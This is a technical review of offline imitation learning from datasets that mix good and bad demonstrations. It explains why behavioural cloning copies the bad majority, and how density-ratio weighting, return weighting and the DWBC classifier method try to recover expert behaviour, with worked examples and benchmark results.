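# Learning good actions from mostly bad data: why policies fail to separate them, and how contrastive objectives try to

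## Learning to act from recordings of mixed quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of others performing it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, together called the expert. This definition requires the agents to be proficient, but large collections of recorded behaviour usually come from people or machines of very uneven skill and care, and a learner that copies all of them alike can pick up the faults of the majority.

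A company that wants to build a self-driving car, for example, may have a large collection of logs from human drivers. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) describes this situation, in which the trips have no labels and some may include running red lights or driving too close to other vehicles. At every moment of a trip, the car is in a state $s$, which covers its speed and position, the traffic around it and the colour of the light ahead. The driver takes an action $a$, which is some combination of steering, throttle and brake. A complete trip is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The company wants to use these logs to learn a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

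The return of a trip, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$, is the sum of the rewards at each step, for instance for progress toward the destination. Its cost, $C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t$, is the sum of its safety violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most a threshold $\kappa$. A driver who runs every red light arrives early, so the recorded trip has both a high return and a high cost. Liu and colleagues regard such trajectories as a temptation for the learner.

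"Bad" behaviour therefore means two different things in this literature. For Burnwal and colleagues, a bad run does well at the task but breaks a rule on the way. In other experiments, the bad runs come from an untrained or half-trained controller that can barely walk. Such runs are easier to separate from expert ones, because a robot that falls over looks unlike an expert almost from the start, whereas a driver who ran one red light may have driven like everybody else for the rest of the trip.

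### Learning without new trials

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, often over thousands or millions of steps. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues) gives two reasons why this is often impractical: trials are too expensive, and somebody has to supply the rewards. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's real attempts use time, equipment, energy and human effort. A failed attempt may also cause damage, for example if a car drives through a red light while learning.

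Rewards are hard to specify. Someone must write a formula that scores every moment of driving, and a policy trained on a slightly wrong formula will drive slightly wrong. Costs are no easier to specify. Burnwal and colleagues note that toxicity in conversation and safety limits in surgical robotics are hard to score step by step, and that it is easier to mark a whole trajectory as one to avoid.

In offline imitation learning, the learner gets a fixed collection of state-action records, without reward or cost labels, and tries nothing out during training. If the learned policy errs slightly at one step, the next state differs a little from the recorded one, and the next error may be larger. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) describes how such small errors can quickly take a policy entirely outside the states in its data. An offline learner cannot collect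 new records of how a good demonstrator would act there.

Most experiments in this field use simulators, where trials are easy to run and the rewards are known. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) defend this as a compromise, because estimating a policy's quality from logs alone is not yet reliable and tests on real machines are hard to standardise. So researchers remove the rewards from the training data and use the simulator afterwards to score the learned policy. Fu and colleagues warn that many researchers also use the simulator to tune their methods' settings, which makes the results look better than a practitioner without a simulator should expect.

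### Three kinds of data

The recordings come in up to three collections. The good set is a small number of trajectories that someone has labelled as expert or desirable. The bad set is a small number labelled as undesirable. The pool is large and unlabelled, and it mixes both kinds. Write $d_G$, $d_B$ and $d_U$ for how often each state-action pair turns up in good behaviour, in bad behaviour and in the pool. If the pool contains nothing else, then

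$$d_U = \eta\, d_G + (1-\eta)\, d_B,$$

where $\eta$ is the good share. Practitioners rarely know $\eta$, and Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, who write a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour in this form, call it notoriously hard to identify.

Almost everyone has a pool of recordings of mixed quality. A set of known bad recordings is often the next easiest to get, because many are collected anyway. Jang and colleagues mention black-box data from crashed vehicles and toxic replies reported by chatbot users. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) adds medical records of treatments that ended badly, and observes that expert recordings may be missing or too few. Good recordings are harder to label because someone has to check the whole trip to call it good, while running one red light is enough to call it bad.

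The experiments in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reproduce this scarcity. For each simulated walking task, the good set is a single expert trajectory and the bad set is ten trajectories. The pool is an entire dataset of random or mediocre behaviour with 30 unlabelled expert trajectories mixed in. For the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the random dataset holds a million steps and each run lasts 1,000, so the expert runs make up about 3% of the pool.

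Real logs are probably less cleanly divided than the two-part mixture. Costs vary by degree, so *OSIL* (2026) treats its pool as trajectories of varying cost. Burnwal and colleagues built their pool from the extremes. Among runs with above half the total reward, they labelled those in the top quarter of cost bad and those in the bottom quarter good, and left out the rest. A method that succeeds on such a pool has not been tested on runs in between, such as those of a mostly careful driver. Good behaviour can also involve more than one quality. Seo and colleagues point to driving data that mixes fast, risky manoeuvres with safe, conservative ones, where neither driver is the one to copy outright.

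### Cloning, occupancy and divergence

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning applied to a dataset $D$ of recorded actions:

$$\min_\pi \; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Behavior cloning adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose the pool holds 100 approaches to one red light, and drivers stopped in 20 of them and drove through in 80. The policy with the lowest loss then stops with probability 0.2. Cloning reproduces the proportions of actions in the data, which is desirable when all the recordings are good but a problem when most are bad.

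Weighted cloning lets each recorded action count by a weight $w(s,a)$:

$$\min_\pi \; -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_U}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

If every stop at that light has a weight of 5 and every violation a weight of 0.25, the 20 stops count for 100 and the 80 violations for 20, so the policy now stops five times in six. The hard part is choosing $w$. Even methods that start from different mathematics, such as those of Jang and colleagues and of Hoang and colleagues, finish by using weighted cloning to turn their solution into a policy.

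The cloning loss contains no term for where the policy's own actions lead. The occupancy distribution does take that into account. It measures how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \cdots\big], \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. If the policy drives and the trip ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the trip ends at exactly that state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average trip lasts 100 steps. Not every distribution can arise this way, since a car must reach a junction before its trip can end there. Methods that work with occupancy therefore have to impose the Bellman flow constraint, which rules out the impossible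 distributions.

To say that one distribution lies close to another, most of this literature uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. Its value also depends on the order of $p$ and $q$. If a policy stops at the light half the time and good drivers stop nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.51 with the policy first and about 0.37 with the drivers first.

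The order of the distributions in a KL divergence affects what it penalizes. Belkhale and colleagues show that the cloning loss equals, up to a constant, a KL divergence with the demonstrator first, averaged over the states the demonstrator visited. Methods that match occupancy distributions often put the policy first, as in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d_G)$. A divergence with the data first is large when the policy leaves out things the demonstrators did, while one with the policy first is large when the policy does things they rarely did.

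The support of a distribution is a cruder notion, and sometimes a more useful one:

$$\operatorname{supp}(d) = \{(s,a) : d(s,a) > 0\}.$$

Support is the set of state-action pairs that occur at all. A manoeuvre that careful drivers perform once a year belongs to their support just as much as braking does. According to Seo and colleagues, a constraint on support limits where a policy can act but not how often it acts there.

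### Reading a density ratio off a classifier

Many of the methods need a density ratio such as $d_G(s,a)/d_U(s,a)$, which is how much more probable a pair is in good behaviour than in the pool. Estimating the two densities separately is hopeless when a state consists of camera images or dozens of joint angles. A discriminator, a classifier trained to tell two datasets apart, gives the ratio without them. Let $c(s,a)$ be its output between 0 and 1, high for pairs that look as if they came from the good set. Training solves

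$$\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_G}[\log c(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_U}[\log(1-c(s,a))].$$

Now fix a single pair. It contributes $d_G \log c + d_U \log(1-c)$ to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $d_G/c = d_U/(1-c)$, and therefore

$$c = \frac{d_G}{d_G + d_U}, \qquad \frac{d_G}{d_U} = \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

In the red-light example, suppose that good drivers always stop, but only 20% of drivers in the pool do. If we consider only that state, the best classifier outputs $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$ for stopping, which gives a ratio of $0.83/0.17$, or about 5. The ratio for driving through is 0, so a policy cloned from the pool with these ratios as weights always stops.

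This formula remains valid when the pool contains hidden good trips, because $d_U$ already includes them. Ranking pairs also doesn't require knowing the share of good behaviour in the pool. Seo and colleagues show that, under the mixture equation, ranking pairs by their good-to-pool ratio gives the same order as comparing good behaviour with bad.

The method's weakness is that the ratio is hard to estimate accurately. A classifier output of 0.99 means a ratio of 99 and 0.999 means 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change a weight tenfold. The mixture equation also limits the true ratio to at most $1/\eta$, which is about 33 when 3% of the pool is good. A classifier that has memorised a single good trajectory can easily exceed this limit.

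### How to read the scores

Results in the cases come on two main scales. D4RL, the collection of tasks and datasets that Fu and colleagues released, reports a normalised return:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A score of 0 is the average return of uniformly random actions, and 100 is that of a reference expert for the task. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these returns as −280.18 and 12,135, so a policy with a return of 6,000 scores about 51. Scores can exceed 100. Hoang and colleagues (2025) list expert scores ranging from 75 on a simulated kitchen task to 119 for a simulated robot hand that hammers a nail, so a score of 90 can mean near-perfect imitation on one task and a visible shortfall on another.

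The D4RL dataset names also recur. "Random" data comes from a randomly initialised policy, "medium" data from one whose training stopped early, and "expert" data from a fully trained one.

DSRL, a safety benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers 38 tasks, including nine in the MetaDrive driving simulator. It scores each policy on return and cost. The return is rescaled so that the lowest value observed for the task becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 or 100. The cost is the policy's average cost divided by the limit $\kappa$, so a policy counts as safe at 1 or below. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets the limit at 10 per run for one family of tasks and at 5 for the other two, including MetaDrive.

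Return and cost have to be read together. When Seo and colleagues cloned ten high-return runs on each MetaDrive task, the policies averaged a return of 0.76, which is good progress, but their average cost of 1.68 was about two-thirds over the limit on violations. A policy counts as safe if its cost is under 1, and lowering the cost further doesn't improve its rating. Because the criterion is an average, a "safe" policy can still have runs far over the limit. With a limit of 10, nine runs with no violations and one with a cost of 60 average 6, which is 0.6 of the limit and passes.

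Burnwal and colleagues guard against this by also reporting the mean cost of the worst 20% of runs. They use their own scale, though, on which a cost of 0 and a return of 1 match those of a reference policy that had access to the true rewards and costs.

The red-light example worked because it assumed we knew how good drivers behave at that light. In practice, the good set may be a single trip that never passed the light, or there may be no good set, only a folder of accidents and a very large pool of recordings. What makes the good actions recoverable from such data?

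## Copying everything when most of the data is bad

Behavioural cloning does not separate good actions from bad ones. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains why this is a problem for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The cloning loss is right for an ideal dataset of intended behaviour, but the robot only has the recorded dataset, which includes mistakes. Minimising the loss on that dataset trains the robot to repeat them. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, we can calculate exactly what such a learner ends up doing.

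### What a perfect clone learns

The cloning loss equals a KL divergence plus a constant, and the divergence is zero only when the policy matches the data. As in the red-light example, a perfect clone therefore takes each action in a state $s$ as often as the pool does, so $\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s) = d_U(s,a)/d_U(s)$, where $d_U(s)$ is how often the pool visits $s$.

Now insert the mixture equation $d_U = \eta\, d_G + (1-\eta)\, d_B$. Let $\pi_G$ and $\pi_B$ be the policies behind the good and the bad runs, so that $d_G(s,a) = d_G(s)\,\pi_G(a\mid s)$, and likewise for the bad runs. Then

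$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s) = \eta(s)\,\pi_G(a\mid s) + \big(1-\eta(s)\big)\,\pi_B(a\mid s), \qquad \eta(s) = \frac{\eta\, d_G(s)}{\eta\, d_G(s) + (1-\eta)\, d_B(s)}.$$

At each state $s$, the clone is a weighted average of the good and bad policies. The weight on the good policy, $\eta(s)$, is the local good share, which is the fraction of the pool's visits to $s$ that come from good runs. It equals the overall good share $\eta$ only where good and bad runs reach the state at the same rate. A side street that only careful drivers use has a local good share of 1, even if careful drivers make up a tiny part of the pool, so a clone will drive well there.

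The simplest case has one state and three actions. The local good share is then just $\eta$, here 5%.

| Action | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour | Clone of the pool | Share of its records that come from good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0395 | 76% |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 5% |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.5705 | 0.1% |

Good behaviour favours the first action and almost never uses the third, but the clone takes the first only 4% of the time and the third 57% of the time. More recordings would not help, because these are the probabilities the clone would learn from infinite data. The clone would prefer the first action to the third only if more than half of the pool were good.

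The pool contains the information needed to do better. About three-quarters of the records of the first action come from good runs, even though good runs are only a twentieth of the data. The second action is common in both kinds of run, so it doesn't help identify which kind a record came from. The cloning loss doesn't use this difference between the actions because it weights every record equally.

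### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps. Each step offers five actions, only one of which is right, and a run succeeds only if all ten actions are right. Experts always choose correctly and produce 5% of the runs in the pool. The other 95% come from a policy that chooses at random and so is right one time in five. The success rate of a policy cloned from this pool depends on where a wrong action leads.

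In one version of the task, a wrong action sends the run onto a separate branch for good. Every run starts in the same state, where the clone is right with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.24$. But only a fifth of the random runs reach the second state on the correct path, and only a twenty-fifth reach the third. The local good share rises along the path, and the clone's chance of choosing correctly rises with it, from 0.24 to 0.37, 0.65, 0.89 and 0.98 over the first five steps. At step $h$ it is

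$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95\times 0.2^{\,h}}{0.05 + 0.95\times 0.2^{\,h-1}}.$$

In the product of the ten probabilities, each numerator cancels the next denominator. The clone therefore succeeds with probability $0.05 + 0.95\times 0.2^{10}$, or almost exactly 5%, which is also the success rate of the runs in the pool.

In the other version, a wrong action spoils the run but leads to the same next state as the right one. For example, a car that runs a red light ends up on the same road as one that waited. Random runs now visit all ten states as often as expert runs do, so the local good share stays at 5% in every state. The clone is right with probability 0.24 at each step and succeeds with probability $0.24^{10} \approx 6.3\times 10^{-7}$.

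Both pools contain the same proportion of perfect runs, yet one clone succeeds nearly 80,000 times as often as the other, because a clone chooses its action from the current state alone. When good and bad runs follow separate branches, a run that has reached the sixth correct state almost certainly came from an expert, so the clone learns to copy experts there. When they share the same states, reaching the sixth state is no evidence that the driver was an expert. The clone in effect draws a new driver from the pool at every junction, and to succeed it must draw an expert or a lucky random driver ten times in a row.

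Even with separate branches, nearly all of the clone's failures happen in the first three steps, where errors are also most damaging. Belkhale and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far a learned policy drifts from the states its demonstrator visits. The bound weights the mismatch in actions at each step by the number of steps remaining, so in a ten-step task, a mismatch at the first step counts ten times as much as one at the last. Mixed pools are probably worst early on, because good and bad runs tend to start from similar states.

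### When noisy recordings hurt, and when they help

Li, Xu and colleagues analyzed the problem formally in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (2023). They ask whether a learner with a few expert runs and a supplementary set of runs from a worse policy should clone both sets together or only the expert runs. They measure the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return $V(\pi_G)$ minus that of the learned policy. Tasks last $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

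If the learner clones only the $N_G$ expert runs, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,H^2}{N_G},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The gap vanishes with enough expert runs, but it can be large when there are few. The square of $H$ appears because the clone can meet a state missing from its data at any of the $H$ steps, and an error there can cost it the rewards of all the steps that follow.

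If it clones all $N$ runs together, the bound becomes

$$(1-\eta)\big(V(\pi_G) - V(\pi_B)\big) + \frac{|\mathcal S|\,H^2 \log N}{N}.$$

The second term is usually smaller than before, because $N$ includes every run. Adding more data does not shrink the first term if the share of good data stays the same.

An earlier version of the paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), gives a short proof of the first term. A perfect clone of the pool visits each state-action pair as often as the pool does. Expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by these visits, so the clone's return is $\eta V(\pi_G) + (1-\eta)V(\pi_B)$. Subtracting this from $V(\pi_G)$ leaves the first term. Li and colleagues also construct a task that shows the loss can be unavoidable. The system never leaves its starting state, and at every step the expert's action gets a reward of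 1 and the other policy's action gets 0. If 5% of the data is good and the task lasts 100 steps, the expert's return is 100 and the clone's is about 5.

This result concerns rewards that add up over steps, so it doesn't contradict the ten-step task with shared states, where the clone did far worse than the pool. If each right action in that task earned one point, experts would score 10 and random runs 2, for a pool average of 2.4. The clone, averaging 0.24 points per step, would also score 2.4. But it would hardly ever produce a perfect run, because its right actions are scattered over all its runs, while the pool's are concentrated in the experts' runs. This difference can matter a great deal for safety. A cloned driver could commit no more violations on average than the drivers in the logs and still almost never complete a clean trip, even if one logged trip in twenty was clean.

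The theory also shows that the harmful recordings are those of wrong actions in states that experts visit. If the worse policy never visits those states, its runs don't change what the clone does there, and the bound is the same as for cloning the expert runs alone. In the mixture formula, the local good share is then 1 in every state the expert visits.

Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking robots, with one expert run for each. Cloning that run alone gave an average normalised score of 38%. They then added a million steps from the training history of a reinforcement learner that quickly became an expert, so much of the added data was good. Cloning all the data raised the score to 92%. In another test, they instead added ten clean expert runs and five runs whose recorded actions they had replaced with random ones, which put wrong actions in the states that experts visit.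 Cloning all the runs scored 35%, slightly less than cloning the single expert run, even though 11 of the 16 were clean.

That average combines gains for some robots with losses for others. The extra data raised the return for Ant, a four-legged robot, and for HalfCheetah, from 931 to 5,561. It lowered the return for Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 2,468 to 558, and for the two-legged Walker from 1,738 to 518. Hopper and Walker fall over easily, which may be why occasional random actions hurt their returns so much. Li and colleagues also ran a test with only one step, so a wrong answer couldn't affect later ones. The task was to classify pictures in one style with the help of pictures in five others. Adding the other styles lowered average accuracy only from 84.1% to 83.6%.

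### Cloning 18 mixed pools

Hoang and colleagues ran a broader test on 18 datasets. Eight are the walking datasets described earlier, for the same four robots, with 30 expert trajectories among random or medium runs. Another eight involve a simulated robot hand that twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Each of these has 100 expert trajectories in its pool and 25 trajectories in its bad set. The last two, from a simulated kitchen, have only one complete expert run in the pool. The bad trajectories come from the same data as the pool, so a user could obtain them by labelling a few runs in the pool.

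Cloning the whole pool scored 26.4 on average, compared with 2.9 for cloning the single labelled expert trajectory. These averages cover very different situations, as the table shows. The shares of good data were calculated from the sizes of the D4RL datasets and are measured in steps, not runs.

| Rest of the pool | Datasets | Good share | Cloning the pool | Cloning one expert run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
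| Walking, random | 4 | about 3% | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Walking, medium | 4 | about 3% | 64.2 | 3.5 |
| Hand, human demonstrations mixed with runs of their clone | 4 | about 2% | 14.2 | 2.5 |
| Hand, human demonstrations only | 4 | about 70% | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen, partly completed tasks | 2 | about 0.1% | 43.8 | 2.4 |

For the walking robots, the random and medium pools contain the same share of good data, but the clone scores six times as high when trained on the medium pools, which fits the result of Li and colleagues. When 97% of the data comes from a non-expert policy, the clone performs roughly as well as that policy, and 30 expert runs make little difference. Most of the advantage of training on the whole pool rather than the single expert run comes from pools where most of the data is fairly competent. For Hopper with random data, training on the single expert run scored 17.9, against 4.9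 for the whole pool.

The four hand datasets that mix expert runs with only human demonstrations do not test learning from mostly bad data. D4RL has just 25 human runs per task, so the 100 added expert runs are the majority. Cloning still scores only 8.8, and the reason may be that the pools are too small or that the human and expert actions are too inconsistent with each other. For the kitchen data, the true good share is higher than 0.1%, because the partly completed data includes some runs that solve the whole task.

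The baseline of one expert run also varies widely between studies. Hoang and colleagues got an average of 3.5 from it on the four walking robots, while Li and colleagues got 38%. They used different experts and training set-ups, which apparently can change the score tenfold. The evidence that cloning wastes the good runs in the pool is firmer, because the best method in the same comparison, which also uses the labelled runs, averages above 90.

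### Would reward labels solve the problem?

It is natural to reply that all this comes from throwing the rewards away. If every recorded step carried a reward, the learner could see which runs went well. Offline reinforcement learning does use such rewards, learning from a fixed dataset to predict the return that follows each action. Its predictions are unreliable for actions missing from the data, though, and tend to be too high. As Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, explain, most algorithms therefore penalise the policy for departing from the data:

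$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_U}\big[C(s,a)\big].$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the predicted return, $C(s,a)$ measures how far the policy's action at $s$ is from the recorded action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers the whole pool, so the bad majority dominates it as it dominates the cloning loss.

Suppose that good drivers brake with force 1 at a light and bad drivers with force 0, that 5% of the records are good, and that $C$ is the squared difference. The penalty alone is smallest at a force of 0.05. If the predicted return rises by one unit per unit of force, the best compromise is $0.05 + 1/(2\lambda)$, which is 0.15 for $\lambda = 5$. The predicted return moves the policy toward the good drivers' force, but not far. A smaller $\lambda$ would move it further, but the policy would then rely more on predictions about actions that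 nobody recorded.

In experiments published earlier the same year, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, mixed small amounts of expert or medium data into random data for the four walking robots. Three leading offline algorithms, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, exploited the good runs only in part. The remedy was to sample each run $\tau_i$ with a weight that grows exponentially with its return,

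$$w_i \propto \exp\big(R(\tau_i)/T\big),$$

with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best runs. This improved all three algorithms, and it helped plain cloning as well. The cloning scores for the expert mixtures, averaged over the four robots and put on the 0–100 scale, are as follows.

| Expert share of the data | Plain cloning | Cloning with return weights |
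|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 13 |
| 5% | 10 | 77 |
| 10% | 11 | 102 |
| 50% | 32 | 108 |

Even when half the data came from experts, plain cloning scored only 4 on Hopper, though it scored 80 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah runs all last equally long because the simulator never ends them early. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, which happens almost at once under random actions, so filling half the dataset takes a huge number of random runs. From the spread of returns that Hong and colleagues report for this dataset, experts seem to have produced only two or three runs in a hundred. All runs begin in nearly the same position, so the share of good actions there is only 2% or 3%, and the clone falls before it gets to the states that only experts reach.

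HalfCheetah also shows that a neural network does not clone its data perfectly. With 10% expert data, the formula of Li and colleagues gives a score of about 11, but the network scored 2, the same as when trained on purely random data. With 50%, the formula gives about 47, but the network scored 80. A likely reason is that networks trained on continuous actions output roughly the average recorded action. A tenth of an expert's movement doesn't move the robot forward, but half may be enough to reach states where all the data comes from the expert.

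The return weights failed at an expert share of 1%, probably because there were too few expert runs, not because most of the data was bad. With $T = 0.1$, the setting for two of the three offline algorithms, an expert run weighs about 22,000 times as much as the worst run. Sampling with these weights raises the expert share from 1% to more than 99%. But reweighting cannot add new expert runs, and 1% of a million steps contains only about ten.

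Weighting runs by return also favors lucky ones. Hong and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a coin flip that pays 1 or nothing. If the learner keeps only runs that returned more than 0.8, all of them are winning coin flips, so it learns to always flip the coin and earns only 0.5 on average. Return weights still helped in three simple control tasks with random disturbances, so this bias does not always make them useless. They also require complete runs, because a fragment has no total return.

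*Beyond Uniform Sampling* removes this requirement by learning a separate weight $w(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, chosen to maximise the average weighted reward $\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)]$. On its own, this objective would put all the weight on the moments when rewards arrive, such as the end of a successful trip. The method therefore also requires the weight flowing into each state to equal the weight flowing out, so the steps that lead to a reward receive weight too. The learned weights improved the offline algorithms across 72 imbalanced datasets, and they clearly beat weighting whole runs when the datasets were 20 times smaller and the starting states more varied.

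Reward labels therefore help only if the algorithm also uses them to decide which data to stay close to, and only if the rewards capture what makes a run bad. If the driving logs reward progress, the drivers who ran the red lights get the highest returns, and weighting by return would make the clone copy them more faithfully. Adding a penalty for each violation would fix this, but it requires the step-by-step labelling that offline imitation learning is meant to avoid. Without those labels, the weights have to come from another source, such as a comparison with a few runs that somebody has checked.

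## Weighting recorded actions by how expert-like they look

If we knew exactly how often each action occurs in good behaviour and in the pool, we could weight each record by the density ratio $d_G/d_U$. In the three-action example, the first action gets a weight of 0.60/0.0395, or about 15.2, the second gets 1.0 and the third about 0.018. Multiplying these weights by the actions' frequencies in the pool gives 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, exactly the good policy's probabilities.

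This works for any pool, because the pool's distribution cancels out of the loss:

$$-\sum_{s,a} d_U(s,a)\,\frac{d_G(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}\,\log\pi(a\mid s) \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_G}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

As Li and colleagues explain, the weights correct the loss to what it would be if the expert had collected all the data. In the ten-step task with shared states, right actions get a weight of 1/0.24, or about 4.2, and wrong ones get zero. This raises the clone's success rate from less than one in a million to 100%.

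So bad data does no harm in itself, as long as the ratios are exact and the pool has enough records of good behaviour, and it can even help a little. By a standard approximation, 1,000 weighted records from the three-action pool are equivalent to roughly 100 records of good behaviour, although only 50 of them come from good runs. The rest of the benefit comes from bad runs that happened to take the second action. If weighted cloning fails, either the ratios must be wrong or the data must lack something the policy needs.

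### Training a classifier on a pool that hides good runs

In *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) introduce DWBC, which gets its weights from a classifier. It needs a small set of good demonstrations and a pool of mixed quality. Ordinary classifier training would label every state-action pair in the good set 1 and every pair in the pool 0, which would mislabel the good runs in the pool.

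With unlimited data, this mislabelling would be harmless, because the classifier's output $c$ would still give the correct density ratio. But a robot's joint angles never repeat exactly, so a flexible network can output 1 for every labelled pair and 0 for every pair in the pool, including those from hidden expert runs.

Xu and colleagues therefore borrow a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning that works with labelled positive examples and an unlabelled mixture. Their classifier minimises

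$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d_G}[-\log c] + \mathbb{E}_{d_U}[-\log(1-c)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d_G}[-\log(1-c)].$$

The last term removes the good runs' contribution to the middle term. By the mixture equation, these two terms sum to $(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_B}[-\log(1-c)]$, so the classifier in effect trains against purely bad behaviour without any labelled bad runs. Its ideal output is $\eta\, d_G/d_U$, the probability that a record in the pool comes from a good run. This probability is 76%, 5% and 0.1% for the three actions.

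The classifier also takes the policy's log-probability, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, as an input. This can help when the good set covers only the ends of expert runs, while the pool contains their beginnings. Good and bad runs start from similar states, none of which resemble the good set, so the classifier can hardly distinguish them using only state and action. A policy that has begun to learn the expert's actions gives them a high probability, which makes them easier for the classifier to identify. The classifier and policy train in alternation, and each is supposed to improve the other, though they could presumably also reinforce each other's early mistakes.

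### From classifier to policy

DWBC does not use the density ratio as its weight. To make the classifier more robust, Xu and colleagues have the policy work against it by raising its loss. From this they derive the following objective for the policy:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{d_G}\Big[-\Big(\beta - \frac{\eta}{c(1-c)}\Big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{d_U}\Big[-\frac{1}{1-c}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

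The fractions are the rates at which the classifier's loss changes with its output. The derivation leaves out how that output responds to the policy, which Xu and colleagues could not compute. The constant $\beta$ keeps the weights on the good set positive. Xu and colleagues also clip $c$ to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so every record in the pool, even an obviously bad one, gets a weight between 1.1 and 10.

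We can work out what this objective would learn from unlimited data in the three-action example. Xu and colleagues used $\beta = 7.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$ for all their datasets. The last two columns compare the results for $\eta = 0.05$, the true good share, and $\eta = 0.5$.

| Action | Good policy | Plain clone | Exact ratios | DWBC, η = 0.05 | DWBC, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
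| Second | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

DWBC does far better than plain cloning in both cases, but it doesn't recover the good policy even with a perfect classifier. Most of the improvement comes from the good set, which has its own term in the loss and so counts heavily even when it is small. Overstating the good share lowers the first action's probability by almost half.

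### How DWBC performed in 2022

For each of the four walking robots, Xu and colleagues took ten expert runs and 1,000 random ones. They mixed three, six or nine of the expert runs into the pool and used the rest as the good set. They did the same for the simulated hand, starting with 100 expert runs. DWBC outscored five alternatives, including cloning the pool and cloning the good set, on 21 of these 24 datasets. It came first on only about half of 12 other datasets, whose runs varied more gradually in quality. Training took 1 hour 44 minutes, twice as long as plain cloning.

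Results differ widely on the hardest walking datasets with a single labelled run. The proportions of good data here are measured in steps and calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Robot | Good share of the pool | Cloning the pool | Cloning the labelled run | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 31% | 0.4 | 45.8 | 90.1 |
| Hopper | 29% | 2.3 | 24.2 | 86.7 |
| Ant | about 4% | 31.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 |
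| HalfCheetah | 0.9% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

All four pools contain nine expert runs and 1,000 random ones. Random runs last about 22 steps for Hopper but 1,000 for HalfCheetah, so expert data makes up a much smaller share of HalfCheetah's pool. DWBC scores lower as the expert share shrinks, and on Ant it does worse than cloning the whole pool.

The limits on the weights could explain much of this. Even if the classifier separated good from bad perfectly, the hidden expert runs would carry about 52% of the total weight for Hopper but only 3% for HalfCheetah, where the random runs would keep 35%. With seven labelled runs instead of one, DWBC scored 43.9 on HalfCheetah, which suggests it depended on the labelled runs there. The impressive Hopper and Walker results are therefore weaker evidence about learning from mostly bad data than the 1,000 random runs make them appear.

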